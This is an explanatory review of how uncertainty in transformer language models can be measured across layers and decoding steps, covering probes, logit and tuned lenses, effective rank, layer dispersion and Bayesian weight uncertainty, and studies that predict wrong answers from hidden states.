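# Uncertainty across layers and decoding steps in transformer language models

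## Hidden states, output probabilities and what "before" means

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks that compute each token through a stack of layers. The computation therefore runs through the layers for each token and along the text from one token to the next. Researchers study how uncertain a model's predictions are at each layer and decoding step, and whether that uncertainty predicts a wrong answer.

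*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways a system could use a reliable warning. It could decline to answer, ask the user to clarify the question, revise an answer that its source documents do not support, or review its reasoning.

Researchers disagree about where a model's uncertainty can first be detected. Some hold that it builds up from layer to layer and from token to token, and that an observer can read it in the model's internal vectors before the output probabilities show it. Others find that the layers mostly resolve uncertainty, or that the internal vectors add little to what the output already reveals. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, since "uncertainty" and "before" each have several meanings. Reading internal vectors requires access to a model's weights, so nearly all the evidence comes from open-weight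 models of 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

### From prompt to token

Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", the model splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. In a model with seven or eight billion parameters, this vector has a few thousand entries. The vectors then pass through the model's layers. The vector for a token position after a given layer is called the hidden state of that position at that layer.

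Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions: it compares the current position with each available one, turns the matches into weights that sum to 1, and adds up what those positions offer in proportion to the weights. In a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for text generation, a position can draw only on itself and on positions before it. The feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the hidden state. Each adds an update to it:

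h(l) = h(l−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, and h(0) is the embedding. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expands the recursion to show that the hidden state after any layer equals the embedding plus every update up to and including that layer's. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A layer can remove information from it only by adding an update that cancels that information, so information tends to persist from one layer to the next.

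After the last layer, L, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

p = softmax(W_U norm(h(L)))

The normalization, norm, rescales the vector, and the unembedding matrix, W_U, converts it into one score for each of the tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. This gives the output probabilities, which are all positive and sum to 1. A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one, while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after adjusting them. The model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again, and each pass is one decoding step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9 each give an answer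 with probability of about 0.73.

One decoding step influences the next through both the text and the hidden states. The model reads the token it has just produced, but that token doesn't show how close the choice was. For example, if the prompt above gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.55 and "Sydney" 0.40, and the model picked "Canberra", the text would contain only "Canberra". Attention also lets the new position use hidden states from earlier positions, including the one that produced those probabilities. Layer l reads the states that layer l−1 produced, so later steps can use every hidden state except the last layer's, which feeds only the unembedding.

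### Two numbers for a distribution

The simplest confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP: the probability of the most likely token or option. Entropy takes in the whole distribution. In bits, it is

H = −Σ p log2 p

with the sum running over all the options. Consider a multiple-choice question on which a model gives its four options the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The MSP is 0.7. The first option contributes 0.36 bits to the entropy and each of the other three contributes 0.33, for a total of 1.36 bits. Four equally likely options would give 2 bits, and a single certain option would give 0.

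Two distributions with the same MSP can have different entropies. A model that splits its probability 0.7 to 0.3 between two options and rules out the others also has an MSP of 0.7, but its entropy is only 0.88 bits. Entropies from different studies are also hard to compare, because some researchers compute them over the answer letters alone, where four options cap the value at 2 bits, and others over the full vocabulary, where 50,000 tokens allow up to 15.6 bits. A wide spread over the full vocabulary may also reflect only differences in wording, since "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer in different tokens. A common remedy is semantic entropy, which researchers compute by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the entropy over the groups.

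### Not knowing, ambiguity and being wrong

A distribution can be spread out because of epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more or better data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world, and no amount of data would remove it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the standard example of a fair coin, where further training could not improve on a forecast of 50 percent heads.

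Language, like a coin toss, can leave uncertainty that more knowledge would not remove. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) discusses an underspecified question about a number of levels, to which both 256 (all of them) and 21 (those before the difficulty stops rising) are valid answers. Even a model with perfect knowledge should be uncertain which answer to give. A clear question also allows many phrasings of one answer, and *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that a model can be epistemically confident and still produce several valid responses.

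*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes an exact way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. It uses a hypothetical set of many models, each a plausible result of the same training data. The total uncertainty is the entropy of their averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of their individual entropies, and the epistemic part is the remainder, which measures how much their predictions differ. If every model gives heads a probability of 50 percent in a coin flip, the total is one bit and all of it is aleatoric. If half of the models give heads 100 percent and the other half give tails 100 percent, the averaged prediction is still 50–50 and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic.

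So we cannot tell from one model's output distribution alone which kind of uncertainty it reflects. The full calculation needs a distribution over model parameters, which is rarely practical for a network with billions of them. *The Role of Ambiguity* finds that the usual scores do not separate the two kinds even when combined.

Most studies use wrong answers as a stand-in for uncertainty when they test their scores. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025), for example, treats a multiple-choice question that a model gets wrong as a case of higher epistemic uncertainty. Kang and colleagues defend this practice by arguing that correctness reflects what a model can answer. That seems fair as a rough guide, but it misclassifies some cases. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, and a valid answer to an ambiguous question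 counts as an error if the answer key lists a different one.

A model can also be wrong without showing uncertainty. Liang and colleagues show a small model whose sampled answers to a mathematics question all give the same wrong result. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that, among the 5 percent of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, the wrong ones still have higher epistemic scores than the right ones. A method that predicts errors may therefore be detecting something other than uncertainty in the model's predictions, such as the topic of the question or a misconception that the model reproduces with high probability.

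### Reading a hidden state

A hidden state is a list of numbers with no labels, and researchers have two main ways of getting something readable out of it.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states. They have the model answer a few thousand questions, store the hidden state at a chosen layer and token for each, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit the classifier to predict the mark. They then test it on questions it has not seen. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries plus a constant.

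The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. Suppose two wrong answers have doubt scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be 1.0 even if every wrong answer scored 0.51 and every right one 0.50. Kang and colleagues tested a probe on the hidden states of LLaMA-3 8B with 1,000 trivia questions and measured an AUROC of 0.850.

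A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden state, but Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may not use it and that a flexible enough probe can exploit chance patterns in its training data. They recommend simple probes and a control with randomly assigned labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, we can learn little about the model from its success.

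The other approach, the logit lens, needs no labels. It applies the model's own output formula to a middle layer, using h(l) in place of h(L). This gives a next-token distribution for every layer, so a researcher can track entropy and MSP from the first layer to the last. Barez and colleagues describe a twelve-layer model given the sequence A B C A B. Under the logit lens, the correct continuation, C, may enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and rank first by the last layer.

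Using the logit lens amounts to assuming that the remaining layers do nothing, and this assumption often fails. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) reports that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the current input token. Middle layers may store information in a different format from the final layer, whose output the unembedding matrix is trained to decode. High entropy under the logit lens can therefore come from the lens rather than the model.

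The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds a correction for each layer. It replaces h(l) with A(l)h(l) + b(l), where the matrix A(l) and the vector b(l) convert the layer's format to the last layer's, and then applies the output formula as before. Suppose that layer 10 already favours "Canberra", but represents it in a direction that the unembedding does not map to that word. A good correction would make "Canberra" the most probable word. Each correction was trained so that the resulting predictions matched the model's final output distribution as closely as possible. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens's predictions were more accurate and less biased than the logit lens's.

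The correction is trained on the model's own output, so it adds no outside information about which answers are right. But it also pulls every layer's reading towards the final output, and Barez and colleagues warn that it can hide intermediate steps of the computation. It is therefore likely to understate differences between the middle layers and the last one.

A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, drops the matching. According to *U-Space* (2026), instead of assuming that later layers do nothing, it uses their average effect, which is how much a small change in a middle hidden state changes the last layer's states at the current position and later ones. The lens shows what a hidden state makes the model more likely to output, either next or later in the text.

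### Three meanings of "before"

The claim that uncertainty is visible in hidden states before it reaches the output probabilities can mean that the signal appears in an earlier layer, that it appears at an earlier decoding step, or that the hidden states contain information about uncertainty that the output probabilities don't.

*Earlier in depth* compares a middle layer with the last layer at the same token. Kim and colleagues use this sense when they track the probability of a single answer letter through the layers with the tuned lens. In its weak form, the claim is that whatever spreads out the output probabilities was already present in some form in earlier layers. This is true by construction, because the last hidden state is a function of earlier ones. The claim becomes interesting when a simple probe or lens can pick up the signal halfway through the stack, or when middle layers show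 a spread that later layers remove. Even then, the signal comes no earlier in the text, because the model runs through all its layers before it emits the token. An observer could at most skip the computation in the remaining layers.

*Earlier in time* means at an earlier token. The hidden state at token 40 might predict an error at token 60, early enough to stop or change course. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests a claim of this kind by probing hidden states early in the reasoning, before the text contains any answer. A fair test compares the hidden state with the output probabilities at the same token. If the output entropy at token 40 predicts the error equally well, the warning is early but doesn't require access to the hidden state. Question difficulty could also explain the prediction, since a hard question is recognisable from the start and more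 likely to end in a wrong answer. Once the study's baseline included difficulty, the hidden states added little predictive value across different questions, though they could still be used to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

*Additional* has nothing to do with order. It means that hidden states improve a prediction for someone who already has the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, define the quantity as a difference:

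gain = AUROC(output information + hidden states) − AUROC(output information)

Whether hidden states appear to add information beyond the output depends on what counts as output information. Li and colleagues include the answer text, the prompt, token scores and the agreement between repeated samples. Many other comparisons use only the MSP, which is one number from a distribution over tens of thousands of tokens. The MSP is much easier to beat than the full distribution, which nearly determines the last hidden state. A high AUROC for a probe alone also does not show that the probe uses information missing from the output. In the trivia test by Kang and colleagues, a trained scorer given only the question, the answer and its token probabilities reached 0.861, slightly above the probe's 0.850. When Li and colleagues asked models to recall the identifiers of security weaknesses and attack techniques,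 hidden states alone detected errors well, but adding them to the output information raised the AUROC by only about 0.004.

Evidence for any one of these claims is not evidence for the other two. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on layer 16 of a 32-layer model, at the last token of the answer, and reports an AUROC of 0.85. That result supports the claim about depth, that a simple classifier can predict errors from a middle layer. The lead time is zero because the answer is already complete. Without a comparison that includes the output probabilities, the researcher also can't tell whether the probe provides any information beyond those probabilities.

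## The view that uncertainty grows as it passes through the layers

Each layer of a language model takes the previous layer's output as its input, so a small disturbance in an early layer can affect every layer after it. Some researchers argue that these disturbances grow on the way to the output, and that they grow most when the model lacks the knowledge to settle on an answer. If they are right, measuring this growth in the hidden states would be a way to detect the model's uncertainty.

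The claim that uncertainty accumulates through the layers means little until its proponents say what varies, because a model's weights and its input together determine every hidden state. If we run a model twice on "The capital of Australia is", we get the same vectors at every layer, apart from tiny rounding differences, so there is no variation that could grow. Ruffenach (2026), in *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling*, ran an ordinary transformer repeatedly as a baseline and measured zero variance between passes, with no change in the most likely token.

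### What can vary

One possible source of uncertainty is the input. Researchers can add a little noise to the embeddings, or paraphrase the prompt, and compare the resulting hidden states. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) varied the disorder of the input in a controlled way and used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into recognisable concepts. It found that transformers used more concepts as the input became less structured, and that even pure noise activated meaningful ones. However, this growth is with the disorder of the input, which is different from growth with depth.

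The weights can also vary. If we draw many sets of weights that are plausible given the training data, each set gives its own hidden state for the same prompt. The spread between these hidden states reflects epistemic uncertainty, as in the many-model calculation for the coin flip.

Sampled tokens are a third source. If one run samples "Canberra" and another samples "Sydney", their hidden states differ from the next position onwards. This randomness enters between decoding steps, though the layers then process it.

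Finally, a researcher can run one model on a thousand questions and compute the variance of the hidden states at each layer. That variance may well rise with depth, but most of it would come from differences in subject between the questions, so it is a poor measure of how uncertain the model is about any one answer.

Whether uncertainty grows through the layers depends on how it is measured as well as on its source. Suppose the input is equally likely to be any of ten paraphrases, which is an entropy of 3.3 bits. If the layers add no randomness of their own, each layer turns each paraphrase into exactly one hidden state. There are then at most ten different states at any layer, so their entropy can stay at 3.3 bits or fall, but it cannot rise. The states can still move further apart, which increases the variance of the hidden state.

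### How a small difference grows

Write f for the combined attention and feed-forward update of a layer, and h(l) for the hidden states of all positions after layer l:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Now change h(l) by a small amount d(l). The residual connection copies the change forward, and the update changes too. For a small enough d(l), the change in the update is J d(l), where J is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that lists how strongly each entry of the update responds to each entry of the state. The difference after the layer is the sum of the two:

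d(l+1) = (I + J) d(l)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so the difference would pass through the layer unchanged if J were zero. The difference grows where the update reinforces it and shrinks where the update opposes it.

With many random perturbations in place of one, the useful quantity is their covariance matrix, S(l), which records how widely they spread in each direction. Applying the rule for a single difference to all of them gives

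S(l+1) = (I + J) S(l) (I + J)ᵀ

where ᵀ marks the transpose. A layer that also injected independent noise of its own would add another matrix on the right-hand side.

A small effect in each layer can add up to a large one across a deep stack. If each layer multiplies a difference by 1.05, then after 32 layers the difference is 1.05³² ≈ 4.8 times its original size, and its variance is about 23 times its original value. If each layer multiplies the difference by 0.95 instead, less than a fifth of it remains.

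Real layers have no single gain. One layer might double differences along one direction and halve them along another, and the next might do the reverse. Each has a maximum gain of 2, yet together they leave every difference at its original size. Tracking all directions requires a covariance matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of entries in the hidden state. With 4,096 entries, the matrix for a single position has almost 17 million values. *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) derives a general formula for passing covariances from layer to layer, but identifies this quadratic growth as a significant obstacle to scaling. Researchers who study language models usually settle for the largest gain or a few test perturbations.

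The equations do not require a gain above 1. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) reviews the theory of networks with random weights, which Poole and colleagues developed in 2016. In a wide, fully connected network, two similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer if the weights are small and less alike if the weights are large. Very deep networks are easiest to train at the boundary between these two regimes.

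The best argument for linking growth to doubt comes from trained classifiers. Farid reports a 2023 finding by Storm and colleagues that the inputs to which a classifier is most sensitive form ridges between the classes. A small change to an input on a ridge can change the classifier's answer, while an input well inside a class keeps the same answer. If language models work similarly, a model should amplify small differences more when "Canberra" and "Sydney" are nearly tied as answers to a question than when it has learned the answer well. The amplification would then measure doubt, even though each run is deterministic. But Storm and colleagues studied fully connected networks, and the prediction for language models still needs to be tested by comparing the amplification on right and wrong answers.

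Some evidence suggests that differences grow inside language models. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports signatures of deterministic chaos, in which nearby starting points separate quickly even though the computation has no randomness. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) describes small perturbations that shrink in shallow layers and grow in deeper ones. It demonstrates this by changing single entries of the hidden state for one input sentence, "Cats are animals", which is a weak basis for a general claim.

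### Growth relative to the hidden state

Even a difference that grows 4.8-fold may have no more effect on the output than it had at the start. The model normalizes the last hidden state before it computes the output probabilities, and most current models also normalize the input to each attention and feed-forward part. What counts is therefore the size of the difference relative to the state:

r(l) = |d(l)| / |h(l)|

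If the difference and the hidden state both grow by 5 percent per layer, the ratio of the difference to the state stays the same through all 32 layers. If the state grows by 4.5 percent instead, the ratio rises by only 17 percent in total. If the state grows faster than the difference, the ratio falls. A difference that only changes the vector's length largely disappears when the model rescales the vector.

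Hidden states grow in length across the layers, and *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured a rapid increase in Llama 3.1 70B. The attention and feed-forward updates seemed to grow more slowly, which made it harder for later layers to change the state's direction. This limits how much new variation a late layer can add, but it doesn't remove existing differences, because the residual connection keeps copying them forward.

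Normalization also limits how sensitive a layer can become. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with and without it. All the runs without normalization diverged. The standard version trained successfully from all five random starting points, as did a version that normalized only the input to attention's matching step and not the residual stream. The study concludes that the main problem was attention becoming more sensitive as the state grew, rather than the growth itself.

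Farid measured both kinds of growth in two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, which have 6 and 12 layers. For each layer, he estimated how much it stretches a perturbation in its most sensitive direction, then subtracted the log of the hidden state's growth from the log of that stretch. The result averaged 2.17 in the fully trained 160M model, which means that a layer stret

ched the perturbation about 8.8 times as much as the hidden state grew. If the sensitive directions of all 12 layers lined up, a perturbation would grow about 200 billion times relative to the hidden state.

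The most sensitive directions of successive layers do not line up. Through the whole stack, a perturbation in the most sensitive direction grew only about a thousandfold. Farid's averages imply that the hidden state grew by a few hundred times, so relative to the state, the perturbation grew less than tenfold in the worst case. Most perturbations would grow less. Training had made the individual layers more sensitive, but it had also made their sensitive directions less aligned with one another.

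These results support a moderate form of the view, in which perturbations in some directions can grow relative to the hidden state. They come from eight 16-token prompts, in models far smaller than those in most work on hallucination. Farid also did not compare questions the models could answer with questions they could not, so the results concern the growth of perturbations in general, not of uncertainty specifically.

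### Effective rank over layers and answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, link the growth of differences to hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. They argue that when a model lacks knowledge, small random differences make its hidden states diverge as they pass through the layers, until the divergence appears in the output as a hallucination. When the model knows the answer, its hidden states stay close together despite the same randomness.

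Their analysis splits the variance of the hidden state h(t) at decoding step t, with θ for the model's weights:

Var(h(t)) = E_θ[Var(h(t) | θ)] + Var_θ(E[h(t) | θ])

The first term, the aleatoric part, is the spread that random sampling produces under one set of weights, averaged over all plausible sets. The second, the epistemic part, is how much the mean hidden state varies from one set of weights to another. For example, suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible, and one entry of the hidden state has a mean of 1 under the first and 3 under the second, with a variance of 4 under both. The aleatoric part is then 4, the epistemic part is 1 (the variance of the two means), and the total is 5.

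Wang and colleagues assume that training leaves little doubt about the weights, which keeps the epistemic part small, and that each layer amplifies minor variations in its input, so randomness accumulates across layers. They conclude that the aleatoric part may grow large enough to hide the epistemic part, so that a single answer reveals little about what the model hasn't learned.

Wang and colleagues do not measure that accumulation. They support it with earlier work, in particular Schoenholz and colleagues' 2016 study of signals in random networks. That theory allows for shrinking as well as growth, and Wang and colleagues note that residual connections and normalization restrain the expansion. Their derivation does not show accumulation across layers either, because it runs over decoding steps. Its lower bound on the variance at step t contains the randomness of the newest token, multiplied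 by the squared strength of the hidden state's response to it, but no term for the variance that already existed at step t−1. The bound therefore shows that each sampled token adds noise, but not that the noise builds up. In an appendix, they describe the analysis as heuristic and its conclusion as a qualitative tendency.

The detection method itself doesn't depend on this theory. It works as follows:

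1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Take the hidden state of each answer's last token at one or more layers, and put these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix.
3. Compute the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the columns extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions.
4. Divide each singular value by their sum, so that they form a distribution p, and compute H = −Σ p ln p.
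5. Use exp(H), the effective rank, as the doubt score.

The effective rank is 1 if all the vectors point the same way, and m if there are m vectors of equal length, all at right angles to each other. Two vectors of equal length have an effective rank of about 1.36 when their cosine similarity is 0.98, which means they are almost parallel, and about 1.93 when it is 0.5. Wang and colleagues interpret the effective rank as the effective number of different meanings among the answers.

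They tested the score on Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-2-13b-chat and Mistral-7B with four question-answering datasets. The main experiments used ten sampled answers and only the middle layer. The average AUROC was 0.764, 0.755 and 0.777 for the three models, and the method came first in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. On each model's average, it beat the best rival by only 0.002 or 0.003. Discrete semantic entropy, which uses no hidden states, came within 0.01 on all three models, so most of the method's performance seems to come from measuring disagreement between the sampled answers.

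The choice of layer made little difference. With ten answers from the 7B Llama model, the average AUROC was 0.764 for the middle layer, 0.760 for the middle five layers combined, and 0.763 for the last layer. AUROC depends on the ranking of the scores, not their size, so the similar results for the middle and last layers don't rule out a growing spread. They do suggest that any growth between those layers did not make wrong answers easier to recognise.

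Wang and colleagues also tested the layers using a single answer instead of repeated ones. They computed the effective rank over every three consecutive layers and averaged the results. The score stayed near 1.9 for nearly all answers, right or wrong, and its AUROC was about 0.57, barely better than guessing. They attribute the failure to aleatoric noise masking the epistemic signal, but the experiment would give the same result if the change from layer to layer had little to do with uncertainty.

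### Dispersion across the layers of one answer

A richer description of a single answer works much better. In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume only that uncertainty shows in how widely a token's hidden states are spread across the layers. A classifier learns whether wrong answers have more spread or less. They chose this loose assumption because an earlier score, which combined the length and angle of the steps between successive layers, behaved differently from one model to another.

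Their method, Sequential Internal Variance Representation (SIVR), computes three numbers for every token in the answer. The generalised variance is the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix across layers, with a small constant added for stability. It is large when the hidden states fill a large volume. The circular variance ignores length and looks only at direction:

c = 1 − |average of the unit vectors of all layers|

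If the hidden states of all layers point the same way, c is 0. With only two layers, c is 0.29 if their hidden states are at right angles and 1 if they point in opposite directions. The third number is the entropy of the output probabilities for that token.

A small transformer then reads the three numbers for each token in order and estimates the probability that the answer is wrong. Srey and colleagues keep the whole sequence because an error may affect only one word. In their example, a model described Praia, the capital of Cape Verde, as a city in Portugal. The generalised variance started high, settled, and then jumped at "Portugal", which an average over the sentence would have hidden.

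SIVR had an average AUROC of 0.795 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.809 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.676 and 0.670 for output entropy alone. The best of the other methods trained on labelled answers reached 0.783 and 0.767. These are a fairer comparison, because output entropy involved no training on right and wrong answers. SIVR's performance also varied a great deal by task. On the 3B model, it scored 0.893 on the trivia questions of TriviaQA but only 0.509, no better than guessing, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

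These scores are not evidence that uncertainty grows with depth. SIVR measures variation across layers within a single deterministic pass, so a hidden state that moved steadily towards a confident answer would also have a large spread. Neither the generalised variance nor the circular variance depends on the order of the layers. Shuffling the 33 hidden states of a 32-layer model would leave both unchanged, so they cannot distinguish a spread that builds up from one that shrinks. SIVR supports the weaker claim that dispersion across layers, combined with output entropy, helps to predict errors.

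### Noise in the neurons and uncertainty in the weights

Accumulation would be easier to study in a model that has a real source of randomness inside it. Ruffenach built one by replacing the feed-forward units of a compact transformer with variational neurons. An ordinary neuron computes one activation from its input. A variational neuron computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution, draws a random value from it, and turns that value into its activation:

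z = μ + σε

where ε is fresh random noise. The same prompt then gives different hidden states on each pass, and averaging the output probabilities over many passes gives the final prediction. Training balances the accuracy of the prediction against a penalty for moving each neuron's distribution away from its prior, a default distribution that the neuron also learns.

Ruffenach trained this model and a deterministic twin on about 20,000 writing prompts with stories. The variational model predicted the next token correctly 24.0 percent of the time, against 22.6 percent for the twin, but its probabilities were less well calibrated. Its top token changed between passes at a rate of about 0.25, and its mutual information was 0.136. Mutual information here corresponds to the epistemic part of the many-model calculation, but it compares random draws inside one model. The twin's change rate and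 mutual information were both zero or close to it.

So uncertainty built into a transformer's internals can reach its output. Ruffenach doesn't report how the spread of the hidden states changes from layer to layer, so it's unclear whether the uncertainty grew on the way. The noise had few layers in which to accumulate. In the main comparison, the neurons of the first layer made real use of their randomness, while those of the second and third stayed almost exactly at their priors. The output also drew on the first layer with a learned weight of 0.94, and Ruffenach describes the deeper layers in such runs as nearly inactive.

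Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, leave the network as it is and calculate the effect of uncertainty about its weights. Training data determine some combinations of weights precisely and others hardly at all. A good indicator is the curvature of the training loss. If the loss rises steeply when the weights move in some direction, the data leave little room for movement there. The method finds a few directions with the highest curvature and assigns each a normal distribution with variance

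σ² = 1 / (βλ + 1/σ₀²)

Here λ is the curvature, σ₀² is the variance assumed before seeing the data, and β sets how much the data count. The method then runs the full network with random sets of weights drawn from these distributions and takes the spread of the outputs as its estimate of uncertainty.

The result depends heavily on β. With λ = 4, σ₀² = 1 and β = 1, the variance is 0.2. Standard Bayesian practice multiplies β by the number of training examples, and with 1,000 examples the variance falls to 0.00025. Edeling and Coveney argue that this makes a method with few directions overconfident, and they prefer not to multiply. In their test on a concrete-strength dataset, using a network of about a million weights, three directions were enough for the 90 percent intervals to cover 90 percent of held-out cases. With the standard scaling, the intervals covered only about 60 percent even with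 50 directions.

Edeling and Coveney's one language-model experiment used a recurrent network with 1.6 million weights that writes molecules as strings of characters. With fixed weights, 8,692 of 10,000 strings described valid molecules. Adding uncertainty to the weights along one direction reduced this to 6,863, and along three directions to 4,435, with more strings running on to the maximum length. The count barely changed under the standard scaling. A small uncertainty in the weights can have a large effect on generated text, but the size of the effect depends on the choice of scaling, which could not be checked in this experiment. Edeling and Coveney call it only a sensitivity study, and did not test whether a wider spread predicted wrong outputs.

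The method also has limits that would apply to larger models. It describes only weights close to one trained solution, assumes they are normally distributed, and ignores all but a few of the directions in which they can vary. It gives the total effect of the weights on the output, so it can't show in which layers the uncertainty grows. Highfield (2026), a science writer and co-author of Coveney's, notes in *How Science Works* that nobody has yet shown that the method detects hallucinations in a chatbot. Edeling and Coveney suggest applying it next to fine-tuned language models. A related technique, Laplace-LoRA, has already improved calibration in such models by treating only the weights added in fine-tuning as uncertain.

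## The view that layers resolve uncertainty and slow settling marks doubt

The prediction can become more definite with depth even if small differences between hidden states grow. Some researchers describe the first layers as producing a rough guess at the next token, which later layers improve as probability concentrates on fewer candidates. On this view, it is a sign of confidence when one token becomes the most probable in an early layer and stays so. It is a sign of uncertainty when this happens only in a late layer, or when the leading token never becomes much more probable than the alternatives.

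### Iterative inference

The iterative inference hypothesis holds that the layers refine one representation step by step, rather than each building a new one. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) traces this idea to work from 2017 and 2018 on residual networks, from which transformers take the residual stream. Supporters of the hypothesis point to self-repair, in which later layers often correct or reduce errors made earlier in the network.

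Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, turned the hypothesis into a test of uncertainty. They use the logit lens to decode a distribution p_l after each layer l, then compute its cross-entropy with a target token x:

C(l) = −ln p_l(x)

This is the same loss that training minimises at the output. It is 0 if the layer gives the target a probability of 1, 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 2.3 at 0.1. If the hypothesis is right, C should fall from layer to layer.

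Answers can differ in their final certainty even if C falls for all of them. Suppose two 32-layer models complete "The capital of Australia is", with only four cities possible. One model has learned the answer well and the other badly. The figures below are invented, and the cities not listed share the remaining probability equally.

| Layer | Sure model: Canberra | Sure model: entropy (bits) | Doubtful model: Canberra | Doubtful model: Sydney | Doubtful model: entropy (bits) |
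|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.40 | 1.92 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 1.99 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.84 |
| 24 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 1.52 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.27 |

Entropy falls at every step in both models, but its final value is about five times as high in the doubtful model. So layers can resolve uncertainty and still leave detectable doubt. The doubtful model also settles more slowly. Canberra leads from layer 8 in the sure model, but only at layer 32 in the doubtful one. At layer 16, C for Canberra is 0.36 in the sure model and 1.39 in the doubtful one. However, the entropy gap is widest at layer 32, where the output probabilities already show the difference.

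### The last word of an idiom

Brothers and colleagues ran their test on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They took 330 English idioms, removed the last word of each, and added an instruction to complete the phrase with a single word. They left out 29 other idioms whose last word takes more than one token. At every layer they computed C for two targets, the missing word and the token the model finally produced. Computing C for the second target doesn't require knowing the missing word, so a system could do it while generating text.

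The median loss for the missing word fell at nearly every layer, both for the idioms the model completed correctly and for those it got wrong. This is good evidence that this model refines its prediction across layers, because training penalises only the final prediction and doesn't require the middle layers to improve. A shrinking distance to the model's own output distribution would have been weaker evidence, since that distance is zero at the last layer by definition.

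There is much less evidence that slow settling marks doubt. The plots show right and wrong completions separating across the layers, but the only AUROC, 0.92, comes from the last layer. There, C for the chosen token is −ln(MSP), so it ranks the answers exactly as the MSP does. Its mean was 0.43 for right completions and 1.91 for wrong ones, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.15. Brothers and colleagues conclude that both the rate and the degree of convergence may indicate correctness, but they measured detection performance only for the degree.

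Their examples also show that a late answer can still be a confident one. For "every cloud has a silver", the leading guess was "fish" from layer 6 to layer 22, and "lining" from then on. For "pie in the", the model went through "midst", "pudding", "mouth" and "pie" before "sky" took the lead at layer 38, yet the final probability of "sky" was above 0.99. For "never", the correct answer, "mind", appeared only at layer 48, with a probability of about 0.03.

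Many of the least certain completions had prompts such as "a" or "green", which have dozens of reasonable endings. Like other scores based on a single output distribution, the measure can't separate uncertainty due to such open prompts from uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. Brothers and colleagues call the study preliminary.

### How steady the refinement is

*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) builds on the hypothesis by applying a range of layers repeatedly to the same hidden state, to try to refine it further without retraining. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) restates the hypothesis as a claim about distance, namely that successive updates should make a hidden state easier to tell apart from those moving toward other endpoints.

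*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed picture of the guesses, using the tuned lens on four models of up to 8 billion parameters. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens in English text made up more than 75 percent of the leading guesses, but only about a third of the final predictions. A common token is the best guess when the model has so little context. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80 percent of those early guesses.

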